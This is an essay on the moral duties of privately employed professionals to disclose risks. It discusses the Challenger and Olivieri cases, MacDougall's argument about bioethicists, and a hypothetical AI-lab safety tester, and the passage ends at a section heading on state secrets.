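# When Judging the Public Interest Is Part of the Job: Duties of Privately Employed Professionals to Disclose Risks

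## Whistleblowing and the conflict of duties behind it

Some private employers hire people to judge whether the employer's own work endangers the public. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI labs), for example, employ staff to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user make a weapon, before customers get access. Suppose a tester concludes that a model has failed. The managers have read the results, think the danger is tolerable and plan to release the model next week. The confidentiality agreement the tester signed on taking the job covers the results, and the people at risk can learn of them only if the tester discloses them.

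If the tester takes the results outside the lab, that is whistleblowing. A whistleblower is someone with inside access to an organisation who takes information about serious wrongdoing or unacceptable risk outside it. James (1980), in *Whistleblowing*, counted only attempts by members or former members to bring an organisation's illegal or harmful activities to public attention, which leaves out a tester who goes quietly to a regulator. The wider definition in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* covers anyone who goes to a person they have no authority to contact, inside the organisation or outside it, so a tester who bypassed a manager and wrote to the board might qualify. It also requires a justified belief that something is seriously wrong, so an employee who carelessly raises a false alarm would not count as a whistleblower.

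Who receives a disclosure matters more than what it is called. An internal report goes to a manager, a compliance office or the board. An external disclosure goes to someone outside the organisation, such as a regulator, a journalist or an outside evaluator (an independent organisation, like METR, that tests a lab's models or reviews its safety work). A disclosure to the press or the public at large is a public disclosure, the kind that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) says raises the most ethical questions. A regulator can examine test results without passing them to the lab's competitors or to people who want to misuse the model, but results published in a newspaper are available to both and can't be taken back.

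Arguments about cases like the tester's often confuse four questions: whether the tester may disclose, whether the tester must, whether the law would protect a tester who did, and whether a tester who kept quiet would deserve blame. Minnesota State's *Confidentiality and its limits*, a textbook chapter on professional ethics, explains the difference between the first two. A person who may release a secret does no wrong by releasing it, while a person who must release it does wrong by keeping it. The chapter's example is Ronald Haeberle, an army photographer who recorded the killing of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai in March 1968 and released his pictures to the press only in November 1969. Hardly anyone thinks he was wrong to release them, but it is much harder to say whether he had to, and sooner. He held the strongest evidence of anyone there, but he was not a professional with a special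 duty to protect the public, and the chapter allows that speaking out may have been more than morality could demand of him. Haeberle explained the delay by saying that the army had trained him to suppress anything unflattering to it. A person who fails in a duty can still have an excuse of that sort, so whether he deserves blame is a separate question. Legal protection is separate too, because a statute may protect someone whose disclosure was a mistake and fail to protect the job of someone who was right to disclose.

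### Two accounts of the duty to the public

Most of the philosophical literature starts from the business ethicist Richard De George. In the wording that Lee's *DeGeorge's Conditions* (2006) reproduces, engineers and other workers in large corporations may go public about a product's safety if the product will do serious and considerable harm, they have told their superiors of their concern, and, having got no satisfaction, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, up to the board of directors. For going public to be an obligation, the employee must also have documented evidence that would persuade a reasonable and impartial observer that the employee is right and the company wrong, and there must be strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

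Other versions of the list differ in ways that would matter to the tester. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* requires the employee to try only as many internal channels as is reasonable given the danger to others and to the employee, rather than all of them. It also requires good reason to believe that disclosure will probably work without an unreasonable burden, whereas the older wording requires strong evidence that it will work. *Corporate whistleblowing* (Novakovic, 2023) lists documented evidence among the conditions for being permitted to speak at all, so a tester with an honest worry but no proof would have to keep quiet. The older version lets the same tester go public after trying every internal channel, provided the harm is real, though without proof the tester is poorly placed to know whether it is.

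In the 1990s, the philosopher Michael Davis raised three objections to this account, which Kline (2006) lists in *On complicity theory* as the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure. De George's conditions treat the whistleblower rather like a passer-by who can save a stranger. We normally expect a passer-by to help when helping requires little sacrifice, but whistleblowers tend to lose their jobs and sometimes their health, so that model is an odd basis for a strict duty (burden). Many celebrated whistleblowers exposed fraud or lies when no injury was left to prevent (missing harm). And whistleblowers often fail to stop what they expose, so a duty that depends on strong evidence of success would seldom bind anyone (failure).

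Davis's own proposal is that the obligation comes "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", in a passage that Oxford University Press quotes. The whistleblower is no passer-by but somebody whose work is part of the wrong. Davis holds that people must reveal what they know, to the public or to a suitable representative of it, when:

- the information comes from their work for an organisation;
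- they belong to that organisation voluntarily;
- they believe that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing serious moral wrong;
- they believe that their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak;
- they have good grounds for both beliefs; and
- both beliefs are true.

The list does not require physical harm or a good chance of success, and it does not make exhausting internal channels a separate condition. Heavy personal sacrifice is also easier to explain, since we expect people to give up more to get out of a wrong they are helping to commit than to rescue a stranger.

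Kline defends De George, arguing that the paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of the older account or misreadings of its model cases. He also argues that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers even when disclosure damages a company's reputation and causes its workers to lose their jobs and its shareholders to lose money. This second argument has some force, because the public wants to hear about a dangerous product whether or not the person reporting it helped make it, and Davis's principle alone would give lawmakers no reason to protect an uninvolved colleague. But Davis was explaining when a person must speak, and the public's interest in hearing about a danger does not by itself determine who must report it.

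### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters for NASA, had spent the day before the launch trying to stop it.

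Boisjoly's *Telecon Meeting* is a first-hand account of how Thiokol came to recommend the launch. The forecast was for an overnight low of 18 °F. The coldest previous launch had been at 53 °F, and when Boisjoly inspected the hardware afterwards, he found that a great deal of hot gas had blown past the seals. Thiokol's engineers wanted no launch below 53 °F. On a conference call that evening, NASA officials asked Boisjoly several times to quantify his concern. He could not, because he lacked enough data and had been trying to get more since October. Thiokol still recommended against launching. A NASA manager then called the data inconclusive, and Thiokol's side asked for five minutes off the line. The general manager, Jerry Mason, said, "We have to make a management decision." Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnie Thompson, went through the evidence again but got only cold stares, and Boisjoly stopped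 pressing his case. Mason told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four senior executives then voted without the engineers, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

As Weil points out in *Whistleblowing*, none of this was whistleblowing. The engineers argued through approved channels and accepted the managers' decision. On De George's conditions, Boisjoly was at most permitted to go further that night, for example by telephoning a newspaper. The harm was grave and his superiors knew his view. He had not gone to the board, but TU Delft's softer wording would probably excuse that because the launch was set for the next morning. It is much harder to show that he had a duty to go further. His evidence had just failed to persuade NASA's managers, who may not have been impartial but did know the subject, and he had no strong reason to think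 that a late call to a reporter would delay the launch.

Davis's conditions bring Boisjoly closer to a duty because they do not consider whether disclosure would be likely to succeed. What he knew came from his work, he worked there by choice, and the joints he had spent months on were about to fly. It is less clear whether he had good grounds to think his managers were doing serious wrong rather than making a bad decision on thin data. He later described the off-line discussion as unethical, but his notebook entry from that night was much milder. He wrote that he hoped the launch would not end in catastrophe and that he disagreed with some of the reasons given for it.

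The accounts differ more sharply over what Boisjoly did afterwards. In *Post-Disaster Treatment*, he recalls company attorneys advising Thiokol's witnesses to answer the presidential commission's questions with yes or no and to volunteer nothing. He ignored the advice, and a few days later he handed a commission member a packet of his memos. The crew were already dead, so there was apparently no harm left to prevent. Calling a false official record a harm would stretch "harm" to mean little more than "wrong". Davis, who used this testimony as his test case, can explain it more easily. Boisjoly came to believe that managers at Thiokol and NASA had been using him for details of the joints, which made them look well informed to investigators while they told only part of the story. If he had kept quiet, his expertise would have made a version of events he thought untrue more credible.

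De George's defenders could reply that Boisjoly testified to protect the future crews who would fly on the redesigned joints. He wrote that he wanted the whole truth told so that the shuttle programme could go forward with proper corrections. Weil accepts that his testimony had implications for the redesign, although she thinks it mainly served to explain a failure that had already happened. If protecting those crews was the point, the case fits De George's older account better than Davis allowed. If the programme had closed for good, Davis could still hold that an engineer in Boisjoly's position had to correct the record, but De George's conditions would give no reason to do so.

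Boisjoly's testimony hurt his position at Thiokol. The company's president of aerospace operations had him kept away from NASA, while management told him how important he was to the redesign. The president later rebuked him for making the company's problems public. By late July 1986 Boisjoly was on extended sick leave, and he never returned.

### What an employee owes the employer

Whistleblowing can breach duties to an employer and to colleagues. Novakovic illustrates this with the case of Jeff Morris, who spent five years pressing the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the financial regulator to deal with planners whose advice was ruining elderly customers. Novakovic argues that when Morris went to the media in 2013, he broke a promise to keep the bank's secrets and breached his loyalty to the bank and to colleagues who might lose their jobs because of the scandal. Staying silent would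 have breached his duty not to let customers come to harm. Even a justified breach can leave what philosophers call moral residue, such as an apology owed or damage to repair.

Philosophers disagree about how much loyalty a whistleblower breaches. Many business ethicists assume that employees owe their firms some loyalty, according to an entry on CIO Wiki, while others see only an exchange of labour for money. Eslami (2023), in *Pro Tanto Wrongness and the Case of Whistleblowing*, goes further and disputes the common premise that whistleblowing is wrong unless something justifies it. He argues that one could as easily presume it right unless something counts against it, and that this would also be a mistake.

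The duty of confidentiality has a firmer basis, since the employee usually promised it. Minnesota State treats it as a prima facie duty, which binds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Under the chapter's rule, a professional may break a confidence when the threat is major, credible, clear and so close that there is no time to look for another way. The chapter developed that rule for people who hold the secrets of patients and clients, and it gives organisations a weaker claim to secrecy than individuals have. Even so, the tester would have difficulty showing that a threat is clear and close enough. The cold at Cape Canaveral was hours away, whereas the danger from a released model may depend on what strangers do with it over months, which is seldom clear in advance.

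When a danger is unclear, employees have a third obligation, a duty to defer to the employer's judgment of which risks are acceptable. Almost any product carries some risk, and somebody has to decide how much is too much. An employee who sees only part of the work, and who could be wrong, has reason to leave that decision to the people who are responsible for all of it. Boisjoly's *Professional Responsibility and Conduct* quotes Ben Powers, a NASA engineer who also opposed the launch: "You don't override your chain of command." Powers's boss had heard his position, and Powers considered it the boss's prerogative not to pursue it. In a similar defence, Mason testified to the commission that the question required judgment because nobody could calculate how the seals would move in the cold.

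That defence is weaker than it sounds. By Boisjoly's account, NASA had always made contractors prove that a flight was safe, but that evening it expected Thiokol to prove that the flight was unsafe. Under the usual rule, inconclusive data would have been enough to stop the launch. Whether a risk counts as unclear, and so whether an employee should defer, depends partly on who has to prove what, and managers under pressure from a customer can change that without saying so.

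How far any of this binds someone may also depend on their job. In *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*, Santoro (2023) argues that whistleblowing should remain a last resort, and that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to oppose a wrong and therefore in their responsibility for it. In *Theories of whistleblowing*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) also allow for a view other than the last-resort one, in which reporting wrongdoing is an ordinary duty of people inside an organisation and part of how it corrects itself. Both works leave open what follows for someone whose job is to look for the danger. In *Whistleblowing and the Bioethicist's Public Obligations*, MacDougall (2014) argues that bioethicists owe no deference to private interests even when a private company pays them. The lab's tester might make the same claim. The lab could answer that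 it hired the tester for advice and gave access to the results on a promise of silence. Does hiring someone to judge the public's risk change the conflict between that person's duties to the public and to the employer?

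## Does a job of judging the public interest end the duty to defer to the employer?

The fullest argument that a job of judging the public interest ends the duty to defer to the employer concerns bioethicists, who study or advise on ethical questions in medicine and biology. Some teach in universities, some help hospital staff and families with hard decisions, and some advise drug companies on planned research. In *Whistleblowing and the Bioethicist's Public Obligations*, D. Robert MacDougall, a philosopher at New York City College of Technology, argues that bioethicists have a stronger duty than other employees to go public about an employer's wrongful or harmful activities. His argument has four steps.

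MacDougall starts by rejecting the usual reason for that conclusion, that people who work on ethics must meet a higher moral standard. He thinks bioethicists have the same basic moral duties as everyone else. In *Are bioethicists more ethical than the rest of us?*, a short notice of the article, Cook (2014) mentions evidence that ethicists at philosophy conferences were no more courteous than other people and just as likely to avoid paying the registration fee. This doesn't show that ethicists have no higher duties, but a safeguard that relied on them behaving better than their colleagues would be a poor one.

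The second step concerns ordinary employees, for whom whistleblowing is a dilemma because they have duties to both the public and a private employer. They owe the employer confidentiality, as well as deference when a risk is unclear. For example, an accountant at a drug company who hears that some patients in a trial have done badly, but cannot tell how badly, should normally leave the matter to the people running the trial.

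MacDougall then says that public servants don't face this dilemma. He thinks they ultimately have obligations to only one party, because their employer is the public. That is debatable, since governments keep secrets too, but the comparison is not essential if the last step holds by itself.

In that last step, MacDougall argues that privately employed bioethicists, like public servants, have no duty to defer to people with private interests. In a passage that Cook quotes, MacDougall says that a bioethicist's employment depends on the widespread belief that bioethicists do not ultimately defer to the employer about acceptable risks but "exercise independent judgment on these matters". If the ethicist always deferred to the manager about a risk, the company would learn nothing by asking for the ethicist's view.

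MacDougall's conclusion requires only an ordinary duty to warn. Anyone who knows of a danger has some reason to warn the people it threatens. An accountant's duty to defer to the employer outweighs that reason whenever the risk is unclear. The ethicist has no comparable duty to defer, so the reason to warn prevails in more cases. The ethicist's "special duty" is therefore an ordinary duty with less weighing against it, and it is no stronger than the duty everyone has to strangers. MacDougall also makes a point about companies that profit from appearing to have independent review, which would strengthen this duty.

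### The Olivieri case

On this question, bioethicists argue most about the case of Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Olivieri was testing deferiprone, a drug meant to remove the excess iron that builds up in patients with thalassaemia major, an inherited blood disorder. Apotex, a Canadian drug manufacturer, sponsored some of the research. In late 1995 and early 1996, six years into the trials, Olivieri began to suspect that the drug might not work.

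Baylis's *The Olivieri debacle* describes what followed. Apotex disputed the risk and saw no need to tell patients about it. Olivieri told the company that she would have to inform the hospital's research ethics board, the committee that reviews studies on people. The board told her to change the consent forms and report her findings to the Canadian drug regulator and other doctors using the drug. When Apotex received the new forms, it ended the trial. On 24 May 1996 Olivieri was warned not to "publish or divulge information to others" about the work without the company's written consent, or she would face legal action. By February 1997 she believed that deferiprone was probably worsening liver scarring in some patients.

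Olivieri's institutions gave her little help. The University of Toronto was discussing a $20 million gift from Apotex, with another $10 million for its teaching hospitals. At the company's request, the university's president wrote to the prime minister about drug patent rules that Apotex said would prevent the gift. The president later apologised. The university accepted that Apotex was behaving badly, but according to Baylis it took no effective action, and the hospital's management worked against Olivieri.

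Baylis, a philosopher at Dalhousie University, was more interested in what the bioethicists did. The hospital had a bioethics department, and the city had a Joint Centre for Bioethics whose stated mission was leadership in the field. An inquiry commissioned by the Canadian Association of University Teachers found no sign that the Joint Centre had spoken publicly about the dispute and called its silence hard to understand. Baylis names one bioethicist in Canada who publicly took up Olivieri's cause, Arthur Schafer of the University of Manitoba. Mary Rowell, a bioethicist at the hospital, wrote to its senior executives in August 1998 about management's failure to respond and its resistance to mediation. She rejects the charge of silence, saying that she supported Olivieri publicly throughout and that the problem was that others did not listen.

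The Olivieri case supports MacDougall only indirectly. Olivieri was a doctor running a trial, not a bioethicist, and she did not need a special exemption from deference. The ethics board had told her to disclose the risks, and her patients could not properly consent to the study if she hid them. The hospital's bioethicists are closer to the people MacDougall has in mind, because their job required them to set aside their employer's interest in the outcome.

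Bioethicists elsewhere in Canada had no secret to reveal and no employer's confidence to break, because a good deal of information about the dispute was public by the autumn of 1998. Baylis blames them for failing to take a stand on public facts. That may be a serious failing, but it is not a failure to blow the whistle, so an argument about deference to employers has little bearing on it.

### Confidentiality without deference

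MacDougall names two duties to the employer, and a job of independent judgment seems to remove only one of them. A company can ask a reviewer to think independently and also to keep quiet about what they see. *Code of Ethics Now Available for Healthcare Ethics Consultants* (Center for Practical Bioethics, 2022) summarizes the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) code for bioethicists who advise on hospital cases. The code requires these consultants to preserve their integrity and also to respect privacy and maintain confidentiality. Because consultants handle patients' secrets, the confidentiality requirement may have more to do with patients than with the hospital's reputation, but the code still shows that one job can require both independence and secrecy.

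If the duty of confidentiality still applies, MacDougall's argument seems to change nothing. An employee owes deference only when a risk is unclear. But Minnesota State's textbook chapter lets a professional break a confidence only when the threat is clear, as well as major, credible and close. Suppose the accountant and the company's ethicist see the same trial data. If the risk is unclear, confidentiality requires the ethicist to stay quiet, even without a duty to defer. If the risk is clear, the accountant need not defer either. The two employees therefore have the same duty in both cases.

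This overlooks that somebody has to decide whether a threat is clear. An accountant who finds that the managers and the company's doctors disagree with a worried reading of the data has good reason to distrust that reading. An ethicist whom the company hired to reach a separate view should consider the managers' evidence and arguments, but should give much less weight to their disagreement itself, especially if they stand to gain. So the ethicist can sometimes be justified in treating a threat as clear when the accountant would not be. This difference matters when the ethicist has strong evidence that the managers dispute. If the ethicist is as unsure as everybody else, the difference disappears and confidentiality still takes priority.

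A bolder reply would be that an employer cannot ask such a person for silence at all. In November 1998 Baylis and others at Dalhousie wrote to the hospital, the medical faculty and the Joint Centre that no terms of employment should ever stop a bioethicist from carrying out certain professional duties, including a duty to draw public attention to unethical behaviour if other means had failed. The people who answered mostly referred them to policy documents, and the Dalhousie group let the matter drop, which Baylis later considered a mistake. The letter shows that some bioethicists understood their role this way well before MacDougall wrote. But it gives no argument that a reviewer who freely promised confidentiality, knowing what the job was, is not bound by that promise.

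Confidentiality protects information, but not every opinion based on it. A reviewer can often say "I did not approve this study" without revealing a patient's record or any data. Saying this may still breach a strict agreement, but it harms the employer less than releasing the records or data would, so a less serious danger could justify it.

### Advising and disclosing

A surveyor who inspects a house for a buyer has to judge its condition independently, but we don't expect the surveyor to telephone the neighbours if the buyer ignores the report. Perhaps bioethicists are independent in the same way. They are free to give unwelcome advice, but other people decide what to do with it and what to tell the public.

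Many ethics posts do look like that. At the Toronto hospital, the director of the research institute had asked Rowell to find out how each side saw the dispute, recommend a process for resolving it and advise him on any ethical issues. *Healthcare Ethics Consultants' Place in the World of Health Care 'Professionals'* (BMJ, 2016) reports that each institution's needs determine what its ethics consultant does, so one hospital's ethics consultation may resemble another's family meeting. Carl Elliott, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota and a persistent critic of his own field, compares asking a hospital ethicist to fix an academic health centre with asking the butler to fix the British monarchy: "He is not there to rule, but to serve" (quoted by The Hastings Center, 2021).

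Chidwick, Oliver and Petropanagos (2021), three ethicists employed by a Canadian hospital system, argue in *Response to Carl Elliott* that Elliott offers a false choice between heroes who lose their jobs and servants who lose their integrity. Their aim is not to defend whistleblowing. They argue that an ethicist without formal power can still win colleagues' trust, raise difficult issues and keep trying after a setback. Their examples from their own work include a checklist of ethical and legal obligations and a project that changed how staff handle consent and substitute decision-making. These are real achievements, and someone who had gone to the newspapers might not have managed them. But none of the examples involves a hospital that wanted to hide a danger from the people exposed to it. They show that ethicists can improve an employer's habits, but not that ethicists can get out a warning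 the employer has decided to suppress.

MacDougall's earlier writing makes it harder for him to dismiss the advisory view. In *Industry Funding and Partiality in Bioethics*, MacDougall (2013) argued against rules to stop bioethicists from taking industry money. His reason was that the field had not agreed whether a bioethicist is more like a judge, who must be impartial, or a public interest lawyer, who takes a side. He also suggested that people working in industry might someday need bioethicists to represent them. His argument about whistleblowing a year later depended on a widely shared understanding that bioethicists judge independently of whoever pays them.

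The two positions are not flatly contradictory, since a bioethicist who takes the side of patients is partial and still owes a drug company no deference. But one who represents the company surely owes it some, and MacDougall had said there might be room for such people. The field also had no settled view of company work that he could appeal to. Two professional societies convened a task force on it, and *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector*, by Brody, Dubbler and colleagues, reports its members' conclusions, which neither society endorsed. Bioethicists still disagree about their wider role. In the journal issue edited by Munro Heesters and Eberl (2026), in *Advocates, Activists, Architects of Moral Space?*, Nada Salem writes that many bioethicists do not consider advocacy part of their job. Advocacy is broader than whistleblowing, but people who reject advocacy are unlikely to share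 a general understanding that their profession requires whistleblowing.

So MacDougall's last step is too broad as a claim about bioethicists, though it is much more plausible for posts in which the employer and the employee both understood that the judgment would be the employee's own.

The surveyor comparison suggests that someone in such a post cannot always treat disclosure as another person's business. A buyer who ignores the surveyor will live under the bad roof, but managers who ignore an ethicist will usually not be the people taking the drug. If the advice stops with the managers, nobody who bears the risk, or represents those who do, gets to weigh it.

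Often somebody else does represent the public. Rasmussen (2006), in *Bioethics Consultation for Pharmaceutical Corporations*, points out that consultants are not the public's only protection from drug companies, because the US Food and Drug Administration provides most of it. A consultant who knows that the regulator has the same data and worry can reasonably leave the decision to the regulator, but the situation is different when the regulator depends on the company to pass the worry on.

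Recent work on AI companies suggests that outsiders do depend on staff in this way. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) examines a scheme in which outside reviewers would check whether AI companies follow their own safety rules, and warns that employees bound by confidentiality agreements may withhold information from the reviewers for fear of breaching them. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), at least 90% of the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation that did wrong. But the sample contained only whistleblowing cases, which normally require inside access, so the figure doesn't show how often inspectors or journalists find things out unaided. The concern about reviewers is stronger evidence, because a company could hire excellent outside reviewers and still keep the important finding from them.

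A reviewer whose job is advisory may therefore leave disclosure to others, as long as those others exist and the finding reaches them. Rowell's letter of August 1998 complaining about management went to the hospital's chief executive and one of its vice presidents. An adviser in that position has done what the job requires, but has not yet told anyone who has the power to act and is somewhat independent of the dispute.

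### The appearance of independent review

MacDougall's point about appearances is the best part of the argument, and it does not depend on what bioethicists in general think their job is. A company that hires an ethicist gets advice, but it can also tell patients, investors and regulators that an independent person has examined the research. Most people will assume that this person would have objected to anything seriously wrong. If the ethicist did object, and the company goes ahead while still mentioning the review, the public will wrongly conclude that the ethicist found no serious problem. By staying silent, the ethicist lets the company keep benefiting from that mistake.

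Outsiders have little chance of correcting the mistake. Rasmussen explains that drug companies keep research projects confidential, so the ethical oversight of those projects is confidential too. If a consultant agreed to give a favourable opinion for a fee, people might never find out. Rasmussen thinks such fraud is unlikely, because the opinion is probably not worth the risk of exposure, and expects the damage to fall mostly on the profession's credibility. But the same secrecy also hides honest objections that managers overrule, and a company can take advantage of that without making a corrupt deal.

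This gives the reviewer a reason to speak that the accountant lacks. Both know about the danger, but the reviewer's work also helps make people feel safe from it. Davis holds that whistleblowers must act because their own work contributes to a wrong. On that view, the reviewer's duty is easy to understand, even if the chance of preventing the harm is small.

Replying to MacDougall's earlier post on industry money, Elliott (2013) writes in *On Pharma-Funded Ethicists* that conflict-of-interest rules exist to stop money from compromising professional duties, and that giving them up because nobody is perfectly impartial would be like giving up showers because nobody is perfectly clean. By the same reasoning, the public can rely on a reviewer who is on the company's payroll. People who hear of an independent review need not believe that the reviewer has no ties to the company. They need only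 expect that the company will not use the review to reassure them after the reviewer has found against the company.

However, the reviewer may be able to end the deception without blowing the whistle, by persuading the company to correct its claim. If the company announced that its reviewer had advised against the study and that the managers had decided to proceed, nobody would be misled about the review. The reviewer should ask for this announcement but cannot force the company to make it.

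Reviewers have more control over whether they approve the work. According to *Clinical Ethics and Professional Integrity* (2023), under the ASBH code, consultants should not give an "ethical justification or stamp of approval" to practices they think inconsistent with agreed standards. A reviewer can follow that instruction without telling anyone outside the company. This is enough if the company then says nothing about the review, but if it implies an endorsement anyway, the people who need to know about the refusal will not have learned of it.

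Resigning has the same weakness. A reviewer who resigns before the company uses the review lends the company no credibility, but resigning quietly afterwards changes very little, because patients who have already read about the review still believe in it and the company can look for a more agreeable successor. According to Rasmussen, finding one would be easy. Bioethicists publish their opinions, so a company can invite one who already holds the view it wants without the consultant ever suspecting why.

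Selection of this kind also limits MacDougall's argument. The consultant gives an honest favourable opinion and the company reports it accurately, yet the public still gets a false impression of how well the project held up under review. A duty to speak up cannot correct this false impression, because the consultant has no objection to disclose, but rules about how companies choose their reviewers might.

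When the appearance does give a reviewer a duty, the duty is to correct that appearance, which usually takes much less than exposing everything the company has done. The reviewer could say, "The company has said that I reviewed this study. I advised against it." That would correct the public's impression of the review and leave it to others to demand the data. MacDougall's conclusion about publicly exposing wrongful or harmful activities goes beyond what this argument supports. A company can also prevent this duty from arising by describing its reviewers accurately, as internal advisers whom managers may overrule in private, but it would then lose the reassurance that the word "independent" brings.

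### When the independent judge is wrong

A reviewer who owes the employer no deference can still be mistaken, even if she is very well informed. Olivieri knew the deferiprone trials as well as anybody, and the company disputed what she found in them. A note in MacDougall's article records that she later became convinced the drug was positively harmful and campaigned against its approval, especially in Europe. Decades later, *Single-center retrospective study of the effectiveness and toxicity* (2019) described the drug's history as one of continuing legal and academic conflict. Olivieri co-wrote that study, so it is one side's account of the conflict.

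An ethicist's mistakes may be even harder to catch. Rasmussen notes that other people can usually test a scientific recommendation by repeating the experiment or seeing how the treatment turns out, but no similar test will show that a moral judgment was correct. Judging a risk involves both scientific and moral questions. Other doctors can check whether patients' livers are getting worse, but not whether an easier treatment is worth a given chance of liver damage, and a reviewer's training gives less authority on that second question. That doesn't mean the managers should settle it, because they have no special claim to speak for the patients either.

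False alarms also become more likely as more people gain the right to raise an alarm. Suppose a company has ten reviewers, each with a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a safe product is dangerous. If their errors are independent and any of them may go public alone, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Reviewers who study the same data will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the figure, but it stays above 5% unless they always err together. A general duty to defer prevents these false alarms, but it also prevents warranted ones, so nobody would want it to apply to every reviewer in every case.

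In MacDougall's defence, managers make mistakes too, and when a product stands to make money, their mistakes are likely to favour releasing it. The reviewer's fallibility is a good reason to have someone else examine the finding before the public acts on it, but not to leave the decision to a more biased judge. Four of Olivieri's colleagues at the hospital, Helen Chan, John Dick, Peter Durie and Brenda Gallie, took roughly this position. By Baylis's account, none of them had the expertise to say whether she was right about deferiprone, and they did not claim that she was, but they defended her right to present her findings to scientists who could judge them.

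A disputed finding should therefore normally go to a regulator, an outside expert or someone else competent to check it. They can dismiss a false alarm before it does much harm, which newspaper readers can't do. Patients already in a trial are a major exception. They need to hear about a possible harm before anyone has proved it, because they are deciding whether to continue.

### Heroes and the cost of speaking

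None of this settles how much a reviewer has to sacrifice. MacDougall's argument removes a duty to the employer from the dilemma, but the reviewer may still lose a job or face a lawsuit. Bioethicists have mostly discussed that problem in terms of heroism. Cook quotes the opening of the Canadian bioethicist Benjamin Freedman's 1996 article "Where are the heroes of bioethics?", where Freedman says he knows of no bioethicist who has acted as a hero in that role.

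Baylis asked Freedman's question about the Olivieri case and answered that the heroes there were scientists. She relied on the philosopher J. O. Urmson, who counted as heroes both people who go far beyond their duty and people who do their duty when fear would stop most others. On that definition, a whistleblower can be a hero whether or not they had a duty to act, so a reviewer might have a duty to do something we would rightly admire.

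The four colleagues who supported Olivieri faced strained friendships and legal bills, and the health of some of them suffered. Dick had recently discovered a new class of blood stem cells. He had several serious health problems during the dispute and struggled to work with his usual drive afterwards. He was also reluctant to hire people into such an atmosphere, and other researchers took the lead. Gallie believes that the hospital disregarded her findings on testing for retinoblastoma, a childhood eye cancer, because of her part in the case. If she is right, children with no connection to deferiprone waited longer for a better test.

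Elliott blew the whistle on the University of Minnesota, where he worked as a bioethicist, after Dan Markingson, a vulnerable man enrolled in a psychiatric drug study there, died by suicide. According to MPR News' *The high cost of medical whistleblowing* (2024), officials ignored him and colleagues dropped him. *The Silence of the Bioethicists* (Turner, 2014) discusses the field's response to the same death, which its title describes as silence. Elliott is a fair answer to Freedman's challenge, but his treatment would encourage few people to do the same. An interviewee told the Library of Congress (2020) that reporting the abuse of research subjects is "all risk and no reward", unlike some corporate whistleblowing, which can bring a share of the money recovered in a lawsuit.

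Savulescu (2004), in *Editor's note*, replied to Baylis that heroism does obvious good but carries burdens, and that some attempts fail. He wanted bioethicists to work together and their societies to help make policy. That would spread the burden, and a statement from a whole society is harder to punish than one from a single employee. But the societies would have to be willing. In 1997 Baylis had proposed a plenary session on the subject for the Canadian Bioethics Society's annual meeting, but the planning committee did not take it up. The following year, the American society held a panel on companies that hide information.

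The personal risk of speaking up also excuses some people's silence much more than others'. Elliott (2021), in *Why Clinical Ethicists Are Not Activists*, stresses that hospital ethicists have little formal power and few job protections, and work where managers discourage or punish dissent. Baylis adds that few bioethicists have tenure. Those inside the Toronto hospital knew the most and had the most to lose. A tenured professor in another province could have criticised the hospital from public sources at far less risk, so fear of dismissal explains little of the silence among such professors. The duty MacDougall describes applies to the insiders. If an employer hires a reviewer to look after the public's interest and then makes speaking up ruinous, a reviewer who stays quiet may have failed in a duty and still deserve little of the blame.

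### A narrower duty

The defensible version of MacDougall's argument concerns particular posts rather than whole professions. It applies when an employer has hired someone to judge a risk to the public, both sides understood that the judgment would be the employee's own, and the employer lets other people rely on it. An employee in that position does not have to accept the managers' view of a disputed risk merely because they are the managers. If the managers overrule an adverse finding and keep using the review to reassure people, the employee has a prima facie duty to ensure either that the finding reaches someone outside the organization who can check it, or that the people relying on the review learn that the finding was adverse.

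The reviewer should first ask the employer to correct the problem, if there is time, and should then reveal only what the correction requires, because confidentiality is still a reason to withhold the rest. The reviewer may also stand to lose too much for disclosure to be required. For the tester at the AI lab, much would depend on what the lab had told people. If it had advertised its tests as an independent check on dangerous models, the tester would owe the public more than a colleague in sales who happened to see the same results. If it had made no such claim, the tester would have a weaker case for disclosing the results outside the lab, based on the danger itself.

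## What public servants owe the public

MacDougall holds that public servants do not face the private reviewer's dilemma because their employer is the public. On that view, a government scientist who tells a newspaper that the drinking water is unsafe is reporting to their employer and has not gone outside the organisation.

A ministry can ask its staff for loyalty and silence only because it serves the public. A company's owners may want a profit for their own sake, and employees agree to help them earn it, but a minister has no private interest that civil servants ought to advance. The Code of Ethics for Government Service, which the US Congress adopted in 1958, told federal employees to put loyalty to country above loyalty to their department. If the scientist's department is hiding the water results to spare the minister embarrassment, it is asking for loyalty that nobody owes it.

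The public also needs help from whistleblowers. Cato Unbound's *The Role of Whistleblowers and the Importance of “Going Public”* (2019) describes democratic government as a principal-agent problem, in which people hire others to act for them and then cannot see whether they do. Voters know little about what happens inside an agency, and the legislators who oversee it often know little more, but a whistleblower knows because they work there.

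A public of millions, however, can't give a civil servant instructions, so it elects people to do that. Suppose the minister has read the water data, taken advice and decided that replacing the pipes this year would take too much money from hospitals. The scientist may think this a terrible decision, but the public appointed the minister to make it. Telling a newspaper also differs from reporting to an employer, because the editor has no public mandate and the readers disagree about how much to spend on reducing risk.

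This objection is weaker when the minister has hidden the data, because voters can't hold a minister responsible for a trade-off they have never heard of. So the idea that the public is the scientist's true employer is strongest when officials have withheld information from the public, and weak when the scientist merely disagrees with a decision that everyone can see.

### State secrets and private judgment

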